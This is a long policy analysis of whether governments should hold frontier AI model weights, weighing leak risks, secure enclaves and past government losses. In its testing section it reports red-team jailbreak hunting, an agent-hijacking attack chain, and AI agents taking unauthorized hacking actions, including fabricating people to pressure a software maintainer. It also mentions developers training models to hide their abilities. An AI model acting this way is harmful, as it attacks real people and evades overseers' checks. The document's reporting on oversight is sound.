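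Harris and Harris also propose a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. The government would instead supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Some people inside the companies wanted more government control. During a tour of one AI company, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier research.

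Nevo's proposal is the closest to a design for custody. The Defense or Energy Department would lead construction of SL5 data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only vetted people who were needed to run the site could enter. The weights would be on government property, but the developer's staff could keep working with them.

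Many of the proposed measures would protect the companies without requiring them to hand over their weights, so it is fair to ask why the state should hold any. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues for assistance, and IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that intelligence agencies pass on warnings about threats while the government learns more about how companies protect their internal models. Nevo's own plan includes better screening of company staff and quarterly mock attacks led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA.

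Supporters of a larger state role reply that companies under commercial pressure won't accept the cost of security. Nevo gives two reasons. First, a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign state hides a backdoor for use in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits don't change. Second, a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that don't.

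Aschenbrenner illustrates the second point with security that slows research by 10%. It may be bad for any one company, but the country would be better off if every company accepted it than if they all worked at full speed and a rival stole the results. A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a more cynical version. He guessed that the company's leaders expected a mild punishment at most for bad security, but expected to lose their power and their "chance at glory" if they fell behind.

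This is a good argument against leaving security to voluntary cooperation, but it doesn't justify handing the models over to the state. If no company will tighten security first, the law can require all of them to do it at once. A later RAND study lists government-enforced security standards for developers of high-risk models as one option. American companies would then bear similar burdens, although foreign competitors would not, and public money could pay for part of the work.

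Standards would help least with a model that turns out to be far more dangerous after training than anyone expected, because its developer can't rebuild a data center in a week. Nevo suggests that small government pilot sites could serve as "emergency" secure facilities for such models. State custody makes the most sense in these cases. A developer that has decided not to sell the model may be willing to give up its own copy. With the made-up figures used earlier, the risk of a leak would then fall from 10% to 5%. If the developer kept its copy, the risk would rise, and neither S. 2938 nor S. 5061 would require the developer to delete it.

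## The case that compulsory hand-over spreads what it is meant to contain

Opponents of compulsory hand-over argue that it would create an extra copy of the model, which raises the total risk of a leak unless the arrangement also makes the developer's copy safer. They add that a government store of many companies' models is a better target than any one company, and that an agency that hacks foreign computers has reasons to keep its findings secret and to share the model with contractors. They also argue that people harmed by a leak would have little redress, which gives the agency less incentive to guard the model.

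Most of this reasoning is older than frontier AI. It comes from disputes over wiretaps, encryption and software flaws, in which governments demanded access and security experts predicted that other people would get it too. Some of those governments got access, so the predictions can be checked.

### A store worth robbing

In 2015 the director of the FBI and the British prime minister wanted technology companies to guarantee that police could read encrypted messages. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) replied in *Keys under doormats* that the keys needed for this would create "concentrated targets". Anyone who stole them would have the same access as the police. Many of the fifteen authors had worked together in 1997 on the risks of key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of everyone's keys. They pointed out then that an organization holding such keys could have a dishonest employee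 or, even with honest staff, fail to keep hackers out.

Their example of concentration is the US Office of Personnel Management. Many federal agencies relied on this one office, which had poor security, and lost sensitive data when hackers broke in. The stolen personnel records also gave outsiders leverage over government employees for years afterwards, and any later scheme for government access would depend on such employees.

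Some made-up numbers show why concentration matters even if the government guards models better than the companies do. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing their model over some period. The chance that all five models leak is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the government keeps copies of all five in a store with a 5% chance of a break-in that takes everything, the chance of losing all five rises to at least 5%. Real losses wouldn't be independent, since the same intelligence service might attack all five companies with the same tools, so the true gap would be smaller. But the 5% might be too low, because thieves will put more effort into robbing a store that holds more models.

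The analogy with keys is imperfect, however, because every person's messages contain something different, while a thief who has the best model gains much less from the second best. A store of five models is therefore worth less than five times as much as one, and its extra value comes mainly from always including whichever model is currently ahead, so the thief wouldn't have to guess which company to attack. The details of how each company trains its models, which S. 2938 would let the Energy Department demand, overlap less than the models do. When the Congressional Research Service warned about concentrating sensitive material in federal systems, it was referring to such details and to cyber-threat data.

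One government's demand may also encourage others. Abelson and colleagues expected other countries to follow if Britain or the United States required access, and asked whether a British developer with users in China would have to provide it to Chinese police. A developer that hands its weights to the US government may find it harder to refuse the EU, Britain or China. If five governments each held a copy and each had a 5% chance of losing it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23%, again assuming the leaks are independent.

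### What an agency does with its copy

An agency that finds a software flaw can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep it secret and use it against foreign targets. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized this secrecy in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, written in May 2017, days after criminals used stolen NSA exploits in the WannaCry attack. He compared the theft to the US military having Tomahawk missiles stolen. Smith wrote that governments had repeatedly lost exploits and should have to report vulnerabilities to software makers "rather than stockpile, sell, or exploit them".

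Smith's point about incentives doesn't depend on Microsoft's motives, because an agency that wants to keep using an exploit has to leave everyone else exposed to the same flaw. Microsoft did have an obvious interest in blaming the NSA for an attack on Windows. Smith also acknowledged that many customers hadn't installed a patch the company had released two months before the attack.

With a model, the secrecy would mostly concern what the agency makes with it. The developer already knows the model exists but may not know which vulnerabilities the NSA has found with it. Warner's bill would give the weights to a center inside the NSA, which both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw. *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline*, from the American security company Recorded Future, describes that process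 as generally favoring disclosure. A model that found thousands of flaws would require the government to make far more of these decisions.

Offensive work also tends to involve contractors, and each contractor that receives the model or its products is another possible source of leaks. Companies face the same risk. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that at least one group got into Anthropic's Mythos through one of the company's vendors.

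The argument about redress is the weakest of the four steps. People can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and Executive Order 14409 gives developers no enforceable rights. Abelson and colleagues asked who would be liable if a flaw in a compulsory access system exposed everyone's information, and any hand-over law should answer the same question. But developers don't pay for most of the harm from a leak either, which is why Nevo wants the government involved. Poor redress may make an agency careless, but that doesn't show it would be more careless than a company.

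### Objections that perfect security would not answer

Critics of hand-over often mix the danger of leaks with other objections. One can separate them by imagining a government copy that could never leak and asking whether each objection would still stand.

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, objects to the power the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the state over which models reach the public, and better security wouldn't reduce that power. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* quotes him calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". "Veto" is a little strong, because the bill lets a developer deploy after complying, whatever the tests find. Reason's own objection is that developers would spend time and money on compliance that they could have spent keeping America ahead, which would apply even if the government's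 copy never leaked.

*Keys under doormats* contains all three kinds of objection. It expresses doubt that companies like Facebook and Twitter would exist if every application had needed certification for police access, and concern about governments with little respect for the rule of law. Accepting or rejecting these two points doesn't settle whether hand-over makes leaks more or less likely.

### Wiretaps and Salt Typhoon

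The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires American phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in. Other countries have similar systems, and their record was poor well before the recent intrusions. Abelson and colleagues describe how someone used the wiretap functions in a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. Vodafone Greece hadn't bought those functions, which came with an upgrade. The upgrade didn't include the auditing features that might have revealed the misuse, and the company noticed only when some text messages went astray. In Italy, insiders at the main phone company appear to have enabled the tapping of 6,000 people over a decade. When the NSA tested switches built to comply with government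 wiretap rules, it found security problems in every one.

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) reported that the hackers were "possibly" inside the systems that handle court-authorized wiretap requests for months. MeriTalk's *Senators Call Salt Typhoon Hack Breathtaking, Want FCC Action* reported that the FBI and CISA later confirmed the hacks, but it says only that the hackers "may have accessed" the wiretap systems.

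Critics of CALEA treat this possibility as the cause of the hack. The privacy group EPIC writes that the hack succeeded "by exploiting a system telcos were required to create". That may be true, but there is little public evidence for it. In late October 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2024) noted that nobody had publicly disclosed the hackers' methods or the specific systems they had targeted.

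American phone networks had many other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the government was warned in about 2022 that security flaws in the networks had created a "perilous" situation. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a House investigation, which found that three Chinese state-owned companies had kept equipment and connections in the United States and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Salt Typhoon might well have broken in even if Congress had never passed CALEA.

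Even so, the law gave the hackers something to look for. A foreign intelligence service can use a list of wiretap requests to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. Chinese hackers had broken into a similar database of surveillance targets at Google some years before 2015. So Salt Typhoon is better evidence that compulsory access creates attractive targets than that it lets hackers in.

In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA also obliges phone companies to protect sensitive information from intruders, as EPIC (2025) explained when it urged the commission to stand by the ruling. The FCC has since rolled back the safeguards it adopted after the Salt Typhoon hacks. A bipartisan Senate bill would replace them with a voluntary framework, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*.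 The safeguards were dropped within two years, while the duty to give the government access has been in force for over thirty. S. 2938 would begin with the same imbalance, because it requires the hand-over of model weights but sets no standard for guarding them.

The wiretap case is only a partial parallel to AI hand-over, though. The wiretap systems belonged to phone companies, ran continuously and had to handle requests from many police forces, whereas handed-over weights would sit in a government store. A developer that sent its weights to the Energy Department on disks wouldn't have to add anything to its own network.

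### China's rule on reporting vulnerabilities

China's 2021 rule is closer to a hand-over, because companies have to give the state the dangerous material itself. A company doing business in China must report a vulnerability in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. In most cases, researchers can't publish the flaw before a patch exists. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, traced where the reports go next.

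The ministry passes the reported flaws to the police ministry and to China's national computer emergency center. The center shares vulnerability data with partners that are supposed to use it for defense. These partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service; Beijing Topsec, a known military contractor; and a university research center that works on both attack and defense. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to telling American companies to report their flaws to CISA and then telling the CIA and NSA to "go partner with CISA" on the database.

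Cary and Del Rosso mostly infer that Chinese hackers use the reports. They argue that organizations with offensive missions "would be negligent" if they ignored such material. They also cite Microsoft, which saw Chinese groups using more zero-days after the rule took effect and thought the rule was a "likely" reason. Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data doesn't make a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states outright that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government and often employs contractors for its operations.

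Some evidence also suggests that the reports don't reach the people who could fix the flaws. The emergency center's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run facilities such as factories and power plants, gained a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had told the makers, they would have released patches, and the flaws would have appeared in the database. At least one foreign company that obeyed the rule told researchers it had received no reports about its own products in return.

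A better-supported case concerns an older database that the Ministry of State Security runs itself. In 2017 Recorded Future compared when flaws appeared there and elsewhere, and concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious ones while its hackers used them. The ministry then wiped the historical data from the website. Companies volunteer for the program that supplies the database, but its 151 members have to meet quotas. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the members must together supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including at least 141 critical ones.

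This evidence supports the step in the argument about offensive agencies, their secrecy and their contractors. It doesn't support the prediction that the stored material will be stolen, because the study documents no theft from any of these databases. The Chinese state apparently used the material as it wanted. From the reporting companies' point of view, however, the capability had already spread to people they hadn't chosen, without a break-in.

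Cary and Del Rosso considered whether the United States should build something similar and advised against it, partly because companies were patching flaws within about nine days on average, which left the government little time to do anything useful, and partly because a shared database would be "a significant target for foreign intelligence services". The warning about foreign intelligence services applies most directly to the clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities under Executive Order 14409. It applies less neatly to model weights, because a thief has to keep stealing new lists of flaws as companies patch the old ones but needs to steal a model only once.

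### The European reporting duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are already exploiting. When the law was still a draft, 56 experts signed an open letter against this duty, according to EFF, an American digital rights group that joined them. The letter, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), predicted that dozens of agencies would have a real-time database of unpatched software and no way to use it to protect anyone. It warned that the database would be a "tempting target" for hackers and that the draft didn't stop governments from using the flaws for spying. The signatories asked for an explicit ban on such use and wanted companies to report only after a fix was available.

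Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline. Manufacturers have had to meet it since September 11, 2026, when the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a single reporting website (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A company files one report with a national response team, which forwards it to teams in the other countries where the product is available. ENISA normally receives a copy at the same time.

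The reports contain less detail than the phrase "real-time database" suggests. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first report needs little more than the names of the manufacturer and product and a title. The general nature of the flaw and the exploit is due within 72 hours, but the full description is not due until 14 days after a fix is available. A national team can also delay forwarding a report if spreading it would be too dangerous. The letter had already addressed part of this defense, arguing that a skilled person who knows a flaw exists can often reconstruct it. But the duty covers only flaws that a malicious hacker has already used, so at least one attacker always knows before the government does.

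No leak from the platform is publicly known so far, but it has been running for only twelve weeks. ENISA has to report security incidents on the platform to the European Commission and the network of national teams, so the public might not hear about a small one. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028.

The European system is the best test of the argument about concentration because it gathers material from every manufacturer on the EU market and distributes it to many governments. That also makes it a poor guide to a store that holds one copy of each model and does not pass them on. *Balancing risk*, an industry statement from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, states the general rule that the number of people who know about a flaw should stay small until it is fixed. The equivalent for a model is the number of people who can copy the weights, which a law can limit.

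### A live access point and a disk in a safe

Supporters of state custody can reply that most of these failures involved systems that had to be available all the time. Abelson and colleagues explain that security engineers would normally keep very valuable keys offline or split them among several people, so that no one could use them alone. The police couldn't do this because they wanted rapid access. A government that needs a model for a month of testing, or as a reserve copy for emergencies, doesn't have that problem. It could encrypt the weights, store them on a machine with no network connection and divide the key between two agencies.

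The other main technical objections in *Keys under doormats* are also much weaker against compulsory hand-over. Police access to encrypted messages would have required hundreds of thousands of developers to add a complicated feature to their products and to stop deleting keys after use. Handing over a file does not change the product that customers use.

This is a good defence of a rarely used copy, but few of the reasons for wanting state custody call for one. NSPM-11 wants frontier models "broadly available" to national security staff, and Warner's test-bed would be open to infrastructure operators, researchers and other agencies. To serve them, the NSA would have to load the weights onto working machines and let many people send requests, which would make the copy part of a live system again, though perhaps on a closed network. An offline copy can also have the Greek problem, where nobody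 noticed the misuse of a function because nobody was supposed to be using it.

The reply is also a problem for people who would rather give the government an account than a file. If the law required every developer to keep a permanent, privileged connection open for government testers, that connection would resemble a wiretap system more than a disk in a safe does. An intruder who got in through it might use the model without its normal restrictions or reach further into the developer's network. The developer could close the connection once it discovered the intrusion, but Vodafone Greece took ten months to discover the one in its network.

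## The case for testing models without taking the weights

A government that wants to know whether a model can write a working exploit has to run the model or have someone else run it, but it doesn't need to own the weights. Supporters of access without transfer argue that officials can learn nearly everything they need through a controlled connection, or from a machine that runs the model without releasing the weights. The developer's risk of a leak, *p* in the earlier formula, would stay the same, and the weights would not face a second risk, *q*.

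British and American institutes have been testing frontier models under voluntary agreements for several years, so this view can be judged on their record. The view is weakest where a government wants to use a model with its own secret information or on isolated networks.

### From structured access to government testing

In what researchers call structured access, the developer keeps the model and lets outsiders use it through an interface. The developer can give more access to people it trusts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, credit the idea to a 2022 paper by Shevlane and a 2023 paper by Bucknall and Trager, among others.

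Testers can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to see the numbers the model computes while producing an answer and to train it further (fine-tuning).

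White-box access may not require possession of the model's weights. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) describes an interface that would give outsiders "de facto white-box" abilities without direct access to the weights. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) made a similar point about base models, the raw versions that developers later train to be helpful and to refuse some requests.

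The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed secure ways to fine-tune systems among the tools the new institute might develop. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and unrelated to the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". Like "access", the word "provide" leaves unclear whether CAISI receives the weights.

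### What the testers received and found

The best public description of such testing is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards that are meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
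- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests

It also switched off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. Weights are not on the list.

AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI strengthened its defenses after each round, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about settings that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

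CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates a computer for the user, and found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

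OpenAI has an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, but AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of safeguards. The CAISI result also shows a limit of the hand-over bills, because the flaws were partly in the software around the model, and a government laboratory with only the weights would have had little chance of finding them.

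Deep access carries risks even when nobody steals anything. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions that AI agents took against real people and organizations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it.

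AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm. The same mistakes could have happened with a local copy, so the incident is evidence about how to run tests but only weak evidence about who should hold the weights. AISI now plans to limit internet access more tightly and use monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It has since found similar behavior in simulations. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

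Voluntary testing also tends to be rushed. AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. A law could require more testing time without making developers hand over the weights.

### Five designs for keeping the weights from the tester

The developer keeps its own copy in all of the designs below, so the table lists only who else could copy the weights.

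| Design | Where the tester's model runs | Who else could copy the weights | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Developer's servers | Someone who breaks into those servers | In regular use |
| Testers at the developer's site | Developer's servers | The same intruders, and testers if the site's controls fail | Proposed for full white-box access |
| Sealed computer, developer holds the keys | Government building | Someone who defeats the chip's protection; the agency is best placed to try | No public example; pilots in commercial clouds |
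| Sealed computer, split keys | Government building | The key holders acting together, or someone who defeats the chip | Joint approval of code piloted; no public example with split keys |
| Hardware built never to release weights | Anywhere | Someone who breaks open the hardware or finds a flaw in it | Proposed |

Testers can use a model through an interface. The developer opens an account for them, perhaps with some filters off, and closes it when the work is done. The testers cannot read the weights, but Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks in outside testing, including stolen credentials and access that outlasts the test. Their work, which Google funded, covers private testers rather than governments, but a government account could create the same risks. Accounts that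 expire automatically and logs of everything a tester does would help with stolen credentials and lingering access.

This design is only as safe as the developer's servers. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it had introduced stricter isolation and begun encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The company took these steps for a model that met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. These measures reduce *p* whether or not a government tests the model.

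**Testers at the developer's site.** *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* proposes secure research rooms on the developer's campus, where outsiders could have unrestricted white-box access. The developer would screen and escort the visitors, keep their devices off its network and check whatever they take away. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and staff screening. The weights run to terabytes, so a visitor would need a device or a network connection to steal them, which the room is supposed to prevent. The visitor could still easily remember how the developer trains its models.

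**A sealed computer whose keys the developer holds.** This design moves the machine into a government building. It depends on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how enclaves work, and a government version could run as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
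2. The agency starts the machine. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a short fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave. Changing any of the software would change the fingerprint.
4. The developer compares the fingerprint with that of software it has already inspected. If they match, it sends the key for the encrypted weights directly into the enclave.
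5. Agency staff send requests and receive answers. When they switch the machine off, the temporary key disappears, and only encrypted data remains on the disk.

Parts of this approach already work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy software. The enclave hid the model from the institute and the test data from Anthropic, and the evaluation took less than two hours after setup. But this was a rehearsal using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of biology data.

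In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported a more serious pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. Outside evaluators tested it on prompts that no model had ever processed, about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. The test ran in an enclave meant to keep the weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google. Trask and colleagues estimated that such an enclave adds less than 5% to computing costs, and found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle.

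The pilot ran in Google's cloud on a single Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, so a machine would need at least 13 such chips to hold one model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also warns that auditors may learn too little from the trusted output of only one chip. Trask and colleagues say their next step is enclaves that span many machines.

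An enclave is harder to secure in a government building. It protects its contents as long as the chip's manufacturer and whoever hosts the computer don't work together against the user. The host would be an agency that could keep the machine for months and might have some of the world's best hardware engineers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cautions that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. So a sealed computer would probably stop a curious administrator or a contractor with a portable drive, but a developer should not count on it to stop a determined intelligence service.

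**Split keys.** The developer and the agency could each hold part of the key to the stored weights. One standard method is to choose a random number $K_1$ as long as the key $K$, give it to the developer, and give the agency

$$K_2 = K \oplus K_1,$$

where $\oplus$ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Each share alone looks like random noise, but $K_1 \oplus K_2$ gives back $K$. A thief would need the encrypted file and both shares, and neither party could unlock the file alone.

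Splitting the key protects the file only while it is in storage. The machine has to combine the shares to run the model, which puts the whole key in one place. Both parties therefore need to agree on what the machine may do with the weights. In the Google pilot, each side uploads its code, and the enclave runs only what both have approved. A party can hide part of its code if that part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google found it too hard to remove all its proprietary functions, so the evaluators had to accept some code they could not inspect.

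**Hardware that runs the weights without releasing them.** The last design would put the weights in a module that answers requests but has no command for reading the weights file. The expert ranking in *AI Security Priorities* placed a tamper-proof "secure weight module" eighth in importance and the wider use of enclaves fourth. Some of its authors work for companies that might profit from its recommendations, but their disclosure does not list these two items among those that match the companies' services.

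A related proposal adds a secure processor next to an ordinary AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A law that relied on the weight module today would depend on hardware that the 2026 agenda still lists as something to develop.

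### Why a temporary copy is hard to end

A government might promise to keep a copy only for a short test, perhaps the 30 days that the executive order allows for early access. If it receives an ordinary file, it then has to delete the file and convince the developer that nothing is left. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

Even if an agency shows that it has erased a particular disk, it cannot show that no other copy of the weights exists. Ordinary training spreads many copies across different chips and saves more along the way. Tamper-proof logs would not rule out another copy either, because someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. Barnett is mainly worried about rival states, each of which expects the other to cheat. An American agency has less reason to cheat an American developer, but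 it could still overlook a backup or a contractor's test machine, and it would find it just as hard to prove that it hadn't.

Cryptographic proofs cannot yet show that a model's weights have been deleted. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model has "unlearned" certain data and that later answers come from the new version. It leaves physical deletion of the old weights out of scope and notes that secure deletion often requires trusted hardware.

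Suppose, for illustration, that a government copy of a model has a 1% chance of leaking in any month. A copy that is completely deleted after one month adds about 1% to the total risk, but a forgotten backup that survives for another five years has about a 45% chance of leaking in that time. If one hand-over in five leaves such a backup, backups add about 9% on average, nine times the risk from the planned month. This comparison overstates the harm, because a five-year-old model would be worth much less to a thief, but forgotten backups could still easily pose a greater risk than the test itself.

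A sealed computer is the best partial answer, because the agency never receives a readable file. The developer can end the agency's access by withholding its own key, and any forgotten backup contains only encrypted data. This works if nobody extracted the weights while the machine was running, which depends on the quality of the chip.

### Tests that change the model

Critics of access without transfer point out that some important tests require more than asking a model questions. Testers may want to fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its normal training hides, or to read and alter its internal values as it runs. Charnock and colleagues accept that black-box testing limits how confident anyone can be in the results. According to Trask and colleagues, some high-stakes tests give evaluators direct access to weights, but usually only evaluators with close ties to the developer,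 such as its own employees.

The reply is that someone can change a model without taking its weights. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface, or prepare the altered version itself, as OpenAI did with its helpful-only models. Testers then have to trust that the altered model comes from the one the company plans to release, though an enclave's signed fingerprint could eventually help confirm this. The work also takes up the developer's staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have enough people with the right experience. This objection justifies a legal duty to provide deeper access and the engineers to support it, but it doesn't show that the weights have to leave the developer.

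### Secret tests on a company's computers

Government testers also have secrets to protect. A question about how to overcome a particular obstacle in building a weapon may reveal what the government knows about that obstacle, and the company can see the question if testers send it through an ordinary interface. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that most proposals for outside testing protect only the developer's secrets, because they keep everything on the developer's servers.

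A company that sees the questions could also spoil the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of a developer training a model to hide its abilities on specific tasks. A company can spoil a test by accident too, when the questions end up in the training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of this in about half of the 31 models it examined.

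Enclaves are designed for this problem, but the Google pilot would not satisfy an agency with classified questions. Google made the model, owned the cloud and ran the services that checked the enclave's signature, so the evaluators had to trust the company they wanted to hide their prompts from. An agency could host the enclave itself, but then the developer would have to trust the agency with the weights. With current chips, whoever doesn't host the machine takes the larger risk. Both sides might accept a machine at a third party's site, though that would add another site for a thief to target.

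### Losing the service overnight

A government that depends on a company's service can lose it without warning, as parts of the NSA did when the June restrictions cut off Mythos 5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that business and government users in allied countries also lost access and had no contractual remedy.

An interruption in access mostly delays testing, but it is far more serious for an agency that relies on a model every day to defend its networks. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, as a fallback. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was noticeably weaker than the most capable closed models when AISI and CAISI tested it in July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting recent flaws in a browser component, it never achieved the most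 serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20.

A sealed computer doesn't remove this dependence as long as the developer can refuse to send the key. The developer can withhold the key to shut out a thief, but it can also shut out the NSA, whether by its own choice or on orders from a government department. If an agency has a copy that nobody can take away, nobody can recall that copy after a leak. Testing loses little without permanent access. For a model that defends vital systems, a government might reasonably decide to accept a higher risk of theft in exchange for permanent access.

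### Networks that connect to nothing outside

Testing a model without taking its weights is hardest on a classified network with no outside connection. NIST's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support testing in classified environments", and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that testing would take place in such environments. Neither account explains where the weights would be, but a closed network would need them inside it, as at Los Alamos.

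The developer could run its own secure site on the classified network, with cleared employees and no agency access to the file. Another option is the sealed computer, but the existing pilots depend on outside connections. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need all parties to be online at the same time, and Google's online services verified the signature in the 2026 pilot. On a closed network, an employee of the developer might have to visit the machine to check its fingerprint and enter the key from a portable device.

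No public example of such an arrangement exists, and the US government has not disclosed whether it wants one. Developers who have seen the White House's unpublished testing framework may know whether "access" on a classified network means providing the model in a sealed machine or as an ordinary file.

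## How the NSA lost its tools and what others did with them

Nobody can directly measure *q*, the probability that a government loses a model, so the best guide is what governments have already lost. Other states used the NSA's lost hacking tools in attacks that cost billions of dollars. The damage is fairly well documented, but ten years later it is still not publicly known how the tools got out.

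### From the first release to EternalBlue

On August 13, 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers posted a set of hacking tools online. It attributed them to the "Equation Group", security researchers' name for a highly skilled team of hackers widely believed to belong to the NSA. Some of the tools broke into firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a company's network. The firewall maker Cisco confirmed that one exploit used a flaw it had not known about. Within a week, The Intercept found a 16-character code in the files that also appeared in an unpublished NSA manual from Edward Snowden's collection, which is strong evidence that the tools came from the NSA. In May 2017, Microsoft stated as fact that the exploits were stolen from the agency. The NSA had still not confirmed that the tools were its own in December 2017, according to The Hill's *WH*.

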